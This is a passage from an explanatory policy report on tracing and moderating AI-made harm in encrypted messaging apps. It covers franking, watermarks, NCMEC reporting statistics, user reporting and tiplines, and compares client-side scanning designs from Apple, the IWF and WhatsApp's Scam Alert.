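| The same content, saved and re-sent | As above, but a second compression may weaken the mark | Breaks: source tracking stops at whoever re-sent it | Holds: franking |
| A screenshot of it | Uncertain: the manifest is gone, but a watermark or fingerprint may still match | Breaks: source tracking stops at whoever sent the screenshot | Holds: franking |
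| Output of an open-weight model | Breaks: no company has an account or log | Holds if people forwarded it in the app: source tracking or Hecate | Holds: franking |
| Text from a model or an automated account | Usually breaks: the main text watermarks identify no user, and short texts are hard to detect | Holds if people forwarded it in the app: source tracking or Hecate | Holds: franking, which identifies the account but not what wrote the text |
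| A real photograph edited with AI | Holds for the account that made the edit, if a mark or log entry survives | Holds for the edited copy if people forwarded it in the app: source tracking or Hecate | Holds: franking |

No scheme in the table connects Alice's account with the AI company to her account on the messenger. She may have used the same phone number for both, or a false name for one of them. Guan and colleagues suggest that authorised investigators could compare usernames, activity patterns and browser cookies, but they didn't test how well this works. If Alice's friend made the video and gave it to her, the AI account and the messenger account belong to different people, so even good evidence can't tie both to one person.

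The last column holds in all six cases because franking proves who sent a message whether or not AI made it. Bob's phone commits to the content he sends, and the mathematics is the same whether that content came from a camera, a video generator or his keyboard. A moderator can therefore act against an account for impersonation or fraud without first determining whether AI was involved. As before, the proof for pictures and video has to cover the attachment as well as the message that points to it.

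Evidence from the AI company is most valuable when tracing through the messenger fails. If Bob saved Alice's video and posted it as a new file, source tracking would identify only Bob, but a watermark or log could still lead to the account that made the video. If Alice used an open-weight model, the messenger's trace may be the only way to reach her. If Bob also re-uploaded that video as a new file, neither method would work and the moderator could identify only Bob. Open-weight models also create a risk of false accusation. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* warns that someone could make harmful content with an open model and add a company's watermark to it, so that the company appears responsible.

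OpenAI says that its watermarks may survive a screenshot, but that taking a screenshot or converting an image to JPEG can make the signals harder to detect. If its checker finds no signals, OpenAI draws no conclusion about where the file came from.

Text carries the least evidence that AI made it. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting, but the detector needs enough words to find it. According to OpenAI, the EU's code doesn't require a mark on outputs shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Bob's "He admits the count is rigged" has six. Even on its own test prompts, with the false-positive rate set at 1%, OpenAI detected between 42% (Romanian) and 69% (Spanish) of marked texts, depending on the language, before it strengthened the watermark for the weaker languages. A messaging service trying to find automated accounts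 would do better to look at how accounts behave, because relying on the watermark would miss many automated accounts and wrongly flag a large number of people who write their own messages.

OpenAI says that a detected mark is evidence that one of its tools processed a file, but not of how much the tool contributed. Brightening a real photograph of the official could therefore give the same detection result as adding a stack of forged ballots to it. The company may be able to tell these edits apart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explains that its software checks uploaded pictures and prompts before making an edit, then checks the edited picture before the user sees it. If the company kept both pictures, an investigator could compare them to see what changed.

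Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics*, propose a way to recover the original photograph without storing it. The service slightly alters each uploaded photograph before editing it, so that a trained decoder can later reconstruct the photograph from the edited picture. To check the reconstruction, the service edits it again and compares the result with the reported picture. If the two are close enough, the service concludes that its own tool made the edit. A moderator could then see what the official was really doing, but not which account requested the edit. Lin and colleagues tested this on Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, which are much older and simpler than today's image generators. The method works only if the service altered the photograph before editing it, so it can't recover the original if Alice used another tool.

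## How much AI-made harm passes through encrypted chats, and does user reporting catch it?

Franking and tracing both begin with a report. If nobody in the group reports Alice's video, the moderator has nothing to verify and nowhere to start a trace. The usefulness of these tools therefore depends on how much AI-made harm reaches private chats and how often recipients recognise and report it. There is some evidence on the amount, most of it from India, and much less on the reporting.

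### AI-made content in donated chats

Nobody can sample encrypted chats from a server, so researchers ask users to donate their messages. For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella collected donated messages from about 400 people in three villages in central and northern India. They belonged to more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups, which had carried over a million pieces of content. He focused on just over 2,000 items that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, and checked each by hand for signs of AI.

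Fewer than a dozen (under 0.6%) were recognisably AI-made. Some were deceptive, such as pictures of a grand railway station that people passed off as a real new building in the city of Ayodhya. One video showed a muscular monk, his lips animated with AI, verbally abusing Muslims. Others were memes, erotic clips and inspirational messages, so the harmful share was smaller still. Garimella found no AI-written text, but he notes that it is hard to recognise and that AI tools for Hindi were still immature.

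He concluded that AI was not a major tool of electoral influence in India. The governing party, the BJP, had spent over a decade building a network to produce and distribute political messages on WhatsApp, and producing them was never the difficult part. He also warned governments against weakening encryption because of AI-made content.

The 0.6% figure is three years old, and image and video generators have improved a lot since. A person checking by eye today would probably find more AI-made items and also miss more. The donors were volunteers from a few villages, and Garimella says they don't represent the country.

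The restriction to viral messages matters even more for this topic. Alice's video would not have had the "forwarded many times" label, and neither would a fake nude that ten classmates shared or a cloned voice message sent to a single victim. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella) uses a later collection of 5.5 million messages, which 3,127 people in the state of Uttar Pradesh donated between April and September 2024, a period that included the general election. Only 1% of those messages had the label, which indicates how much a sample of viral messages leaves out.

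About 65% of the political content in this newer collection was images and videos, and political videos were roughly nine times as likely as political texts to have gone viral. If AI-made political fakes are mostly images and videos, they are in the formats that spread most widely on WhatsApp.

The human annotators in this study labelled messages for misleading claims, hatred and various topics, but not for whether AI had made them. Counting AI-made harm in millions of messages would require software, and the study's results give reason to be careful with it. Nemani and Garimella tested AI models against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful items the software finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score for misleading claims was 0.26, or 0.54 after they corrected for how rare such claims were. The models also did better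 on viral messages than on ordinary ones, so a test on viral content would overstate their reliability. The human annotators often disagreed with each other as well.

Public platforms are much easier to study. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that about 12% of the images in election posts on X were AI-made, compared with about 1% of the texts. The image figure is about twenty times the share Garimella found on WhatsApp, but encryption may have little to do with the difference. *Synthetic Politics* counted every image in posts about an election, while Garimella counted only the most-forwarded items on any subject. On X, a tenth of the people who shared images accounted for 80% of the AI-made ones. If private messaging is similar, which nobody has shown, reports against a small number of accounts could have a large effect.

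### Counts of AI-made abuse images

The largest set of figures on AI and child abuse comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports from companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of the last jump came from Amazon's AI division, which submitted about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after its software flagged possible CSAM in data for training AI models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, human reviewers at Amazon later found that 99.6% were false positives and confirmed only 4,376. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is roughly 400,000, still six times the 2024 figure.

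In more than 145,000 of those 400,000 reports, users had put an abuse file through an AI tool to alter or otherwise engage with it, without a text prompt. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a prompt, and 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed such images. In 12,000 cases, companies found CSAM in training data. A further 133,000 reports had some link to AI but too little information for NCMEC to identify the link.

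Many of these reports describe activity inside an AI tool. If the company caught the user there, the image may never have reached a messenger. By contrast, an image from an open-weight model can be counted only after it reaches a service that detects it or a person who reports it. The figures are therefore good evidence of what AI companies and open platforms detect, but they provide very little evidence of what passes through encrypted chats.

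NCMEC's count of files comes a little closer to an answer. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-made. Companies flagged just over 11,000 as AI-made in the same period, although the reporting form had let them do so since October 2023. The provenance marks described earlier might have helped, but a company has to look for them and report what it finds.

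NCMEC staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Even if all 158,000 AI-made files had arrived that year, they would make up only about 1% of that total. This isn't an estimate of how much abuse material AI produces, because the best fakes may have passed as photographs. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures measure the level of reporting, not how common a crime is. The figures also depend on how hard companies look, and US law doesn't require them to search for CSAM, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains.

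### Young people who find fakes of themselves

A child who finds a fake sexual image of herself knows at once that it is fake, which gives her an advantage over Carol. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims in AI-made abuse material. In many cases, the offender knew the child and had direct access to them. NCMEC is also following cases in which classmates used "nudify" apps and shared the results.

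In *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (Souras, 2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer gave a House subcommittee two examples. In one, someone copied a girl's picture from another middle-school pupil's social media app, inserted her face into pornographic images and posted them on a gaming site. In the other, a child reported an extortionist who claimed to have made a sexual video with AI. He demanded $850 in Bitcoin and threatened to send the video to the child's friends, including over instant messengers.

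The report button works much better for extortion than for fake nudes shared among classmates. An extorted child is in the conversation and has the threat on their own phone, so they can report it. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her in a group chat may not be in the group. In that case she can't report the message herself and depends on a member to report it or tell her about it.

More than 5,700 victims reported directly to the CyberTipline in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which helps young people get explicit images of themselves removed from participating platforms, received over 130,000 requests covering 273,000 images. It accepts both real and AI-made images, and the totals don't separate them. Neither figure includes young people who discovered a fake and told nobody.

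### Why CSAM is the exception

In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022), Riana Pfefferkorn surveyed online services that together had billions of users. More of the services relied on user reports than on automated scanning or metadata analysis. They largely agreed that scanning was the most useful way to find CSAM, but considered it far less useful against other kinds of abuse.

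Whether user reporting catches a harm depends mainly on who receives the material. Targets of harassment don't want the messages, and scam victims will eventually notice the missing money, so both have reason to report. When two people trade CSAM, both want it and both would incriminate themselves by reporting it, which no improvement to the report button will change. A child who receives such material unwillingly from an adult could report the sender, but fear and shame often deter children from doing so.

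Political fakes fall between the two. A group of committed partisans might enjoy Alice's video and forward it even if they suspected it was false, but a mixed group of neighbours is more likely to include someone who objects.

A simple calculation shows how much the audience matters. Suppose each recipient independently has a probability *p* of reporting a message, and *n* people receive it. The probability of at least one report is

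P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, a message to one person has a 1% chance of being reported, but Bob's post to 79 other group members has a 55% chance. In a group of the same size whose members all joined to trade CSAM, *p* might be 0.01%, and the chance of a report would be under 1%. These values of *p* are invented, and real people influence each other's decisions to report. But the formula shows why reporting could work fairly well for fakes that spread through large groups, even if hardly anyone reports, and badly for AI-generated voice messages that impersonate an official to one person at a time.

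NCMEC's count of public reports understates how much CSAM users report. In 2025 it received 170,193 reports from the public and 21.2 million from companies, so the public accounted for 0.8%. But if a user reports a message through WhatsApp's report button and WhatsApp passes the case on, NCMEC counts it as a company report.

Encrypted services can still generate reports. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists 1.39 million from WhatsApp, whose personal chats were already encrypted. The company can examine unencrypted group names and pictures, as well as messages that users report, but the list doesn't break down the total by source. WhatsApp's total was much smaller than Facebook's 17.8 million and Instagram's 11.4 million.

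### What happened when Messenger encrypted its chats

Facebook Messenger is a rough test of whether user reports can replace scanning for CSAM. Reports to NCMEC fell steeply after Meta encrypted chats there by default, but several other things changed at the same time.

| Year | Reports to NCMEC | Of which online enticement of children | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 186,000 | Default encryption on Messenger began in December |
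| 2024 | 20.5 million | 546,000 | Meta began bundling reports in March; a new US law in May made companies report enticement and child sex trafficking; Messenger's encryption was complete by summer |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | 1.4 million | Amazon sent 1.1 million reports, nearly all false positives; Meta scanned more on Instagram |

More than half of the 15.7 million fall in reports to NCMEC in 2024 came from a change in counting. Meta began to combine reports about the same viral image or meme, so one report could cover many users and incidents. NCMEC counted 29.2 million incidents for 2024, so the real decline was about 7 million, or 19%.

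After adjusting for bundling, NCMEC found that Facebook had reported about 6.9 million fewer cases than in 2023, a drop of 39%. Souras told the subcommittee that encryption was the most probable cause of this remaining decline. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) instead wrote that bundling "contributed significantly" to the fall in reports. That is true of the raw totals, but bundling can't explain a decline that remained after NCMEC had adjusted for it.

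The other known causes look too small to explain the drop in reports. In November 2024, Meta stopped reporting a few images that broke its own rules but didn't meet the legal definition of CSAM, which may have removed up to 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and the cloud company Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less than the year before, and NCMEC couldn't explain why. Based on their 2023 totals, a 20% drop at all five would be about 570,000 reports. The new law increased the total.

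The timing fits encryption reasonably well. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* shows that referrals of CSAM cases to identified countries and territories fell by about 24% from the first half of 2024 to the second. But bundling didn't start until March, so it would have lowered the second half more than the first even without encryption. The changes also varied widely by country. For example, referrals fell by 54% in the Philippines and rose by 72% in Ukraine, and NCMEC offered no definitive explanation for any country's change.

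The most plausible conclusion is that NCMEC receives several million fewer reports a year because Meta encrypted Messenger, and that user reports didn't make up for the loss. If users had reported CSAM at nearly the rate Meta's software used to find it, Facebook's total would have fallen much less. This is what one would expect from the services' answers to Pfefferkorn's survey.

The importance of the missing reports is harder to judge. Souras argued that every lost report can represent a child whom nobody will identify or rescue, and that the decline didn't mean fewer crimes. But many reports contain copies of files that NCMEC has already seen. In 2025, 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted were unique. Losing another copy of a well-known image matters much less than losing the first evidence of a child being abused now, and the totals don't show how many of each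 were lost.

The 2025 figures do not show a recovery either. The total rose by 4%, but without Amazon's reports it would have fallen slightly. Reports of enticement more than doubled, partly because of the new law. TikTok sent over 2.1 million reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 590,000 in all of 2023. Meta sent nearly 11 million from all its services, compared with 30.7 million in 2023, but the two numbers cannot be compared directly because of bundling. Meta's expanded scanning on Instagram also produced many duplicates for a time in mid-2025.

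These figures cover CSAM in general and don't show how much of the material that Meta stopped seeing was AI-made. Scanning for known files wouldn't have caught a newly generated image, so its loss may have mattered less for AI-made images than for old photographs that people keep recirculating.

### What stops people from reporting

Somebody usually objects to harassment, fraud and political fakes, but many people who object don't report the message. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites an Anti-Defamation League survey in which 47% of people who had experienced harassment hadn't reported it. The study examined how much privacy concerns contribute to this on encrypted apps.

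Researchers interviewed 16 people who used apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage, for 68 minutes on average. Eleven had reported an unwanted message before. Participants first arranged cards on a digital board to show who they thought received a report and what it contained. They then looked at made-up conversations in which someone revealed something personal, such as a political view or a photograph, and received abuse about it. For each conversation, they explained whether they would report it, to whom, and which messages they would include.

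The number of people in the chat affected willingness to report. One woman said that in a private chat she could delete an abusive photo of herself and never see it again, so she had no need to let a moderator see it. In a group, deleting her copy would leave everyone else's in place, so she would take the risk and report it. This adds to the arithmetic above, because each person in a group may also be more willing to report.

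Participants also doubted that reporting would work. Someone who had sent an intimate photo could save it and post it elsewhere, and a ban might provoke him to do so. If an abuser already knew their home address, closing his account wouldn't make them safer. Reports also had to be handled quickly, because group members would already have seen a photo that was removed after a day.

They were more concerned about the content of their own messages than about metadata, because most assumed the platform already had the metadata. Many would include the surrounding conversation if it showed they had behaved well, but they wanted to leave out anything with an address, a workplace or a phone number. They would share more if moderators couldn't see who they were. Most trusted the platform's moderators more than volunteers in their own community, whom they might know personally, although they expected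 the volunteers to respond faster.

Nearly all of them wanted more control over what a report contained. WhatsApp's option to report a single message gives them some control, and Namavari and Ristenpart's transcript scheme would give them more. Wang and colleagues also suggest that victims might blur an intimate picture and still prove that they received it. Ordinary franking can't do this because the sender commits to the exact file, so a blurred copy would fail the check. Franking would need an additional proof that the blurred picture came from the original.

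The study by Wang and colleagues is a good guide to people's reasons, but not to how common those reasons are. They recruited partly from online privacy forums and chose participants to represent a range of concerns. Most participants had experienced only spam on encrypted apps, so their answers about harassment were largely guesses about what they would do. The mock app also resembled WhatsApp, which may have influenced what they imagined.

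None of the scenarios tested whether people could recognise AI-made content, and failing to recognise it is a further obstacle to reporting. People can recognise a racist insult when they receive one, but they have to suspect that a video is fake before they have any reason to report it. The more convincing the video is, the less likely they are to suspect it. The victim of a voice-cloning scam may realise the voice was fake only after sending money. Reporting the scam then can still get the account banned and protect others, but it can't prevent the victim's own loss.

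### Tiplines

If Carol doubts a video but doesn't want to accuse Bob, she can forward it to a tipline. A tipline is an account on the messenger, usually run by fact-checkers, that anyone can send suspect content to. The fact-checkers examine the content and reply. This works with encryption because the tipline is another recipient of the message. The tipline doesn't need to know who sent Carol the video, and it can't ban anyone.

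*Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) describes a tipline that operated on WhatsApp during India's 2019 election. The tipline received 88,662 text messages and 48,978 images. More than half of the texts and nearly a third of the images repeated something that users had already submitted. Fact-checkers can use these repeats to learn what is spreading in chats they can't see. The study compared the submissions with messages from over 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics.

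India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit set up a similar service for AI-made audio and video in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in that year's general election. The unit belongs to the Misinformation Combat Alliance, which worked on the project with WhatsApp's owner, Meta. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2024), the unit reported that it had received and reviewed hundreds of different audio and video files, most of them videos, and had detected generative AI in them to varying degrees.

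Most of what people sent was not AI-made. The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, said that simple editing methods accounted for most of the manipulated content, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. A real clip with a false caption or a misleading cut can deceive people just as well and takes less effort. Garimella also found few AI-made items the year before, although he looked at what people forwarded, while the unit saw what people found suspicious.

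Hundreds of files is a very small number for a country where Garimella estimates that over 600 million people use WhatsApp. The unit was new and accepted only audio and video, so its total isn't comparable with the 2019 tipline's. Few users probably knew about it, and those who did would submit a file only if they were already suspicious of it. A tipline will tend to receive clumsy fakes and genuine clips that look odd, and to miss the most convincing fakes.

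Checking a video also doesn't stop it from circulating. Garimella told BusinessWorld that fact-checkers had already examined 40% of viral WhatsApp content many times, and people kept forwarding it. If the unit told Carol that the video was fake, she could warn her group and report Bob's message with more confidence, but members of other groups wouldn't know unless someone told them too.

### The missing measurement

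No study has measured how much of the AI-made harm in encrypted chats recipients recognise and report. That would require counting the harmful AI-made messages people received, how many they recognised as fake or abusive, and how many they reported. Garimella made a small count of such messages among viral content in 2023, but did not measure recognition or reporting. The tipline misses fakes that nobody suspected, and Wang and colleagues asked people what they would do in hypothetical cases.

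Researchers could combine these methods. With the donors' consent, experts could look for AI-made items in the messages donors had received, including messages that never went viral. They could then ask donors whether they had noticed that these items were fake and whether they had reported them. This would probably work for political fakes and some scams. It wouldn't work for CSAM, because researchers generally can't collect it lawfully and the people who trade it wouldn't donate it.

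Messaging companies could also answer part of this question from records they should already have. Without access to any more messages, WhatsApp could publish how many user reports its moderators uphold, how many of those involve content they judge to be AI-made, and how many of its reports to NCMEC began with a user report.

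## How does reporting compare with checking messages on the phone?

People who trade CSAM don't report each other, and people who believe a fake see no reason to report it. With client-side scanning, software on the user's device could look for harmful content without relying on reports, by checking content before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it.

Checking messages on the phone takes two forms. In one, the software shows its result only to the user, who decides what to do. In the other, it blocks the file or notifies someone else, such as the company, the police or a child's parents. Both forms can use the same detector, so the main difference is who controls what happens next.

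### Known files and new ones

The simplest check is hash matching. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, wants encrypted messengers to adopt it. IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) calls the design "upload prevention":

1. Analysts at a body such as the IWF confirm that an image is criminal and add its hash to a list. At the IWF, at least two people review each file first.

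2. The messenger's developer puts the list in the app, or gives the app a way to query a list on a server.

3. When Alice attaches a picture, her phone hashes it and compares the result with the list.

4. If nothing matches, the phone encrypts the picture and sends it as usual. If something matches, the app refuses to send it.

Checking with a perceptual hash also catches compressed or resized copies of a listed image. It can't catch a newly generated image, which isn't on any list.

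Finding new abusive images takes a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on examples of abusive and innocent pictures. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by 14 security researchers, explains that a classifier can recognise completely new images of the type it was trained on. The researchers consider classifiers the best way to filter video and usually the best way to filter text.

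Alice's video would probably get past both checks. It isn't on a list, and even if a classifier flagged it as AI-made, that wouldn't show whether it was a deception or a parody. If a moderator upheld Carol's report and added the video's hash to a list, phones could block further copies, but not a new version that Alice generated for the next group.

### How many innocent images for each abusive one?

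Classifiers make mistakes, and nearly all the pictures people send are innocent, so even a rare mistake can produce more false alarms than true ones. Let *b* be the share of images that are abusive, *t* the share of abusive images the classifier finds, and *f* the share of innocent images it wrongly flags. Then

innocent images flagged per abusive image found = *f* × (1 − *b*) / (*t* × *b*)

WhatsApp carries roughly 100 billion messages a day. If one in a hundred contains an image, that is a billion images a day. The table uses the error rates that Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva proposed as a minimum standard for watermark detectors, which are finding 70% of the targets and wrongly flagging one innocent file in 10,000. A classifier for abuse images might do better or worse. Nobody knows *b* for encrypted chats, so the table includes three values.

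| Share of images that are abusive | Abusive images found per day | Innocent images flagged per day | Innocent images per abusive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7,000 | 100,000 | 14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 700 | 100,000 | 143 |
| 1 in 10 million | 70 | 100,000 | 1,429 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because it depends on the number of innocent images. In the middle row, true alarms would equal false alarms only if the classifier wrongly flagged as few as about one in 1.4 million innocent images.

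Amazon's 2025 reports to NCMEC show that ratios like these occur in practice, with about 250 false alarms for each confirmed case. But those reports concerned training data for AI models, which differs from private chats, and Amazon may have set its software to flag too much.

About 170 people could check the alarms in the middle row if each reviewed 600 cases a day, the pace of the WhatsApp reviewers whom ProPublica interviewed. A company could hire that many, but the larger problem is that strangers would look at 100,000 innocent private pictures every day. Many would presumably be family photos of children or intimate pictures of adults, since those are the innocent images most likely to resemble abuse.

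Checking text on the phone can also flag innocent people. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, that Europol used to search text. They argue that using such a list on everyone's phones would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

Matching against a list of known files should produce far fewer false alarms than a classifier, but perceptual hashes sometimes match the wrong picture. The IWF's paper gives no error rate. The EU's current interim rules require companies that scan to publish their error rates and the volume of data they process. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) sets the first deadline at six months after the rules enter into force. Those figures would make a better calculation than this one possible, at least for unencrypted services.

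### Apple's proposal

In August 2021, Apple became the first company to propose a concrete design for client-side scanning. It planned to check photographs being uploaded from a phone to iCloud, its online storage service, rather than messages themselves. The phone would compute a perceptual hash called NeuralHash for each photograph and compare it with hashes of known abuse images. The comparison would use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Apple would be able to examine an account's matches only after there were about 30. Users could avoid the check by turning off iCloud backup for their photographs.

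Apple also announced a feature for children's phones that would look for nudity in messages, warn the child, and in some cases notify a parent. Together, the two features covered both forms of client-side scanning, and Apple treated them very differently once the criticism began.

Apple postponed the photograph scan within weeks and, according to the IWF, reportedly withdrew it because privacy groups objected. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to posts that date a revised version of the children's feature to November 2021 and Apple's abandonment of the scan to December 2022. The children's feature, now called Communication Safety, is still in use.

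The IWF and the security researchers draw opposite lessons from Apple's design. For the IWF, it shows that securely preventing uploads is technically feasible, even though Apple decided not to launch it. Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple had some of the best people in the field and still didn't produce a secure, trustworthy and effective system. Both can be right about the facts, because Apple's cryptography could hide innocent photographs from Apple but couldn't guarantee what would be on the list.

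### The case for blocking known files

The IWF argues that each time someone shares an image of abuse, the harm to the person in it continues. Blocking doesn't depend on someone being willing to report the image. It also doesn't require identifying anyone, which makes the IWF's proposal milder than Apple's. A match stops the upload and, in the version the IWF describes, the platform never sees the message.

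The IWF compares checking messages on the phone with checks that people already accept. Antivirus software compares attachments with known malware, and WhatsApp warns about suspicious links and builds link previews on the phone before it encrypts a message. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton, the IWF's technology chief, calls hash matching the most tried and tested way to detect known content.

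There is some evidence that the idea can work and that people like it, though all of it comes from the IWF. The IWF worked with the software company Cyacomb to test a tool in a closed environment that simulated a private messenger, and concluded that the tool had potential but needed other measures alongside it. The IWF's *High public concern at spread of child sexual abuse images and videos* reports another survey, in which 88% of UK adults agreed that the government should require upload prevention. This shows broad sympathy for the aim, but it is weaker evidence of what people would accept after hearing the objections.

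The IWF's proposal wouldn't solve a problem described in some of its own evidence. The IWF cites a survey of more than 30,000 offenders in which 37% said they had first made contact with children through encrypted messaging apps. Checking messages against a list of known images can't detect a first conversation with a child, or an image that an offender has just generated.

### The case against

Abelson and colleagues object more to having a scanner on every phone than to what it would look for at first. They argue that a change of policy would be enough to extend scanning from abuse images to other material that interests governments, and a software update would be enough to extend it from pictures to text and voice. Users couldn't check what the scanner was looking for, because publishing the hashes of abuse images would help offenders test their files against them.

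They also describe new ways to attack the system. A company's defences protect the list and the matching software on its servers, but when both are on phones, criminals can study them and learn to evade them. A foreign government could try to subvert the organisation that compiles the list, and a violent partner who controls the family's phones could misuse the alerts. The researchers reject the comparison with antivirus software because antivirus software protects the device's owner, whereas a scanner of this kind acts against the owner.

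Security researchers have continued to object. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter on the EU's plans. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning. The letter shows that the objection is widespread among specialists, though the number of signatures doesn't prove them right.

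The sender controls the phone, which weakens every check made there. Franking's sender binding holds even if Bob modifies his app, but Carol's phone has no comparable way to verify that his phone scanned a picture before encrypting it. Her own phone could scan the picture on arrival, but if she and Bob both want to exchange it, they can both use modified apps. Blocking would therefore stop careless offenders more reliably than careful ones, much as tracing would.

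### Where does the encryption break?

The IWF holds that checking messages on the phone doesn't break end-to-end encryption, because the check comes before encryption, nobody decrypts the message afterwards, and the keys stay where they were. Abelson and colleagues accept that the encryption would technically remain, but call this "moot if the message has already been scanned". In their view, once software searches files for somebody else's purposes, it removes the boundary between what a person keeps on a device and what they share, whatever happens to the message in transit.

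The disagreement is clearest when nobody is notified. Suppose Alice's phone holds the whole list, blocks a match and tells no one. No third party learns anything about her message, so the design keeps full client privacy in Scheffler and Mayer's sense, at least with regard to information. But an organisation she didn't choose still decides what she can send. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds regardless of whom the system notifies. In this case, that seems too broad a claim about privacy but a fair warning about control. It would take only one software update to make the phone report matches as well as block them.

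Seemingly minor design details can also determine whether information leaks. In the IWF's alternative design, the phone sends a privacy-protected query to a server, which returns "match" or "no match" without seeing the file. If the server's operator can read a "match" result and link it to Alice, the operator learns that she tried to send a listed image. A system could hide the result from the operator as well, and whether it did so would matter more than whether its developer called it upload prevention.

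### Warnings that stay on the phone

Checks that only warn the user are already common. Instagram uses a detector on the phone to blur nude images for users under 18, according to the IWF. Apple, Meta and Google all use on-device methods to protect people from nude images, according to heise online's *Missing Link*. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a model that analyzes phone calls in real time and warns of a possible scam, for example when a caller asks for payment in gift cards.

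WhatsApp's Scam Alert is the most relevant example, because it works inside end-to-end encrypted chats. Meta (2026) announced it in August as a limited test. Users who choose to turn it on download a model that checks incoming messages from people who aren't in their contacts for the patterns of known scams. If it finds one, it displays a warning that the sender can't see. The user can then block the sender, report the chat, continue, or mark the chat as trusted, which stops further warnings there.

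No message content leaves the phone unless the user chooses to send it. The phone does send counts of warnings and of how users responded to them. It sends these counts without identifiers, at random times, to protected hardware that combines them with other people's counts and adds random noise before Meta sees the totals. So Meta does learn something new from the feature, but only about its users as a whole.

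Meta has also tried to answer the objection that a company could secretly change what a scanner looks for:

- It publishes the model's weights, so researchers can test whether the model detects anything besides scams.
- Cloudflare, another company, signs each version, and the version goes into a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. The phone refuses a model that isn't in the log.
- The phone requests models through a relay that hides its internet address, so Meta can't choose a special model for one person.

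These measures would be much harder to apply to CSAM. A published classifier would let offenders test their images until one passed, and Abelson and colleagues warn that attackers might even extract some of the training data. Scam Alert can be open partly because its purpose is to help the person who runs it. (A scammer can study the weights too, so openness has a cost even here.)

False alarms also do less harm when only the user sees them. If a warning is wrong, the user can dismiss it, and no reviewer looks at the message. A false alarm rate that would be intolerable in a system that alerts the police might only be annoying in one that shows a banner, though people who see too many banners will stop reading them.

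### From a warning to a franked report

Scam Alert already puts a report option next to its warning. If the messenger uses franking, tapping that option could send an ordinary verifiable report. The evidence does not need to include the model's output, because the moderator judges whether the message was a scam.

Such a prompt could help most with messages that impersonate an official to one person at a time. The main obstacle to reporting these messages is that the victim doesn't realise anything is wrong, so a warning would plausibly lead to more reports. If it raised the victim's chance of reporting from 1% to 10%, for example, the moderator would receive ten times as many reports. These numbers are invented, and Meta has published no measurement of the effect.

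Franking could also protect the detector. Meta trains Scam Alert on conversations users have reported. If people could submit invented conversations, they might train the model to flag an innocent business or ignore a real scam. Checking the franking stamps before training would keep out messages that nobody sent, although scammers could still send real messages to accounts they control and report those.

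The decision to report has to stay with the user. An app that reported automatically after a warning would be doing the second form of client-side scanning, and a prompt with "report" preselected would come close. Franking wouldn't correct a mistaken warning. It would only prove to the moderator that the sender had sent that harmless message.

Checking messages on the phone is still far from a general solution. Scam Alert classifies text from strangers, so it would miss Alice's video, which Carol received from Bob in a group they share. If the video still carried a provenance label from Alice's AI tool, the label might prompt Carol to look again. Otherwise she would need a deepfake detector on her phone, and detectors have often failed on political fakes, even when fact-checkers used them.

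| Method | Who decides to act? | What can it find? | Who else learns about the content? | What does it mainly miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franked report | Recipient | Anything a recipient objects to, new or old | The moderator, for reported messages | Material everyone in the chat wants, and fakes that people believe |
| Warning only | User | Patterns the model has learned | Nobody, unless the user reports it | Users who ignore it or turn it off |
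| Blocking known files | Software | Close copies of files on the list | Nobody, if the whole check stays on the phone | New images and modified apps |
| Scanning that notifies others | Software | Listed files, and new ones if it uses a classifier | The company, the police or a parent | Modified apps and, without a classifier, new images |

### The EU: voluntary scanning and an unfinished law

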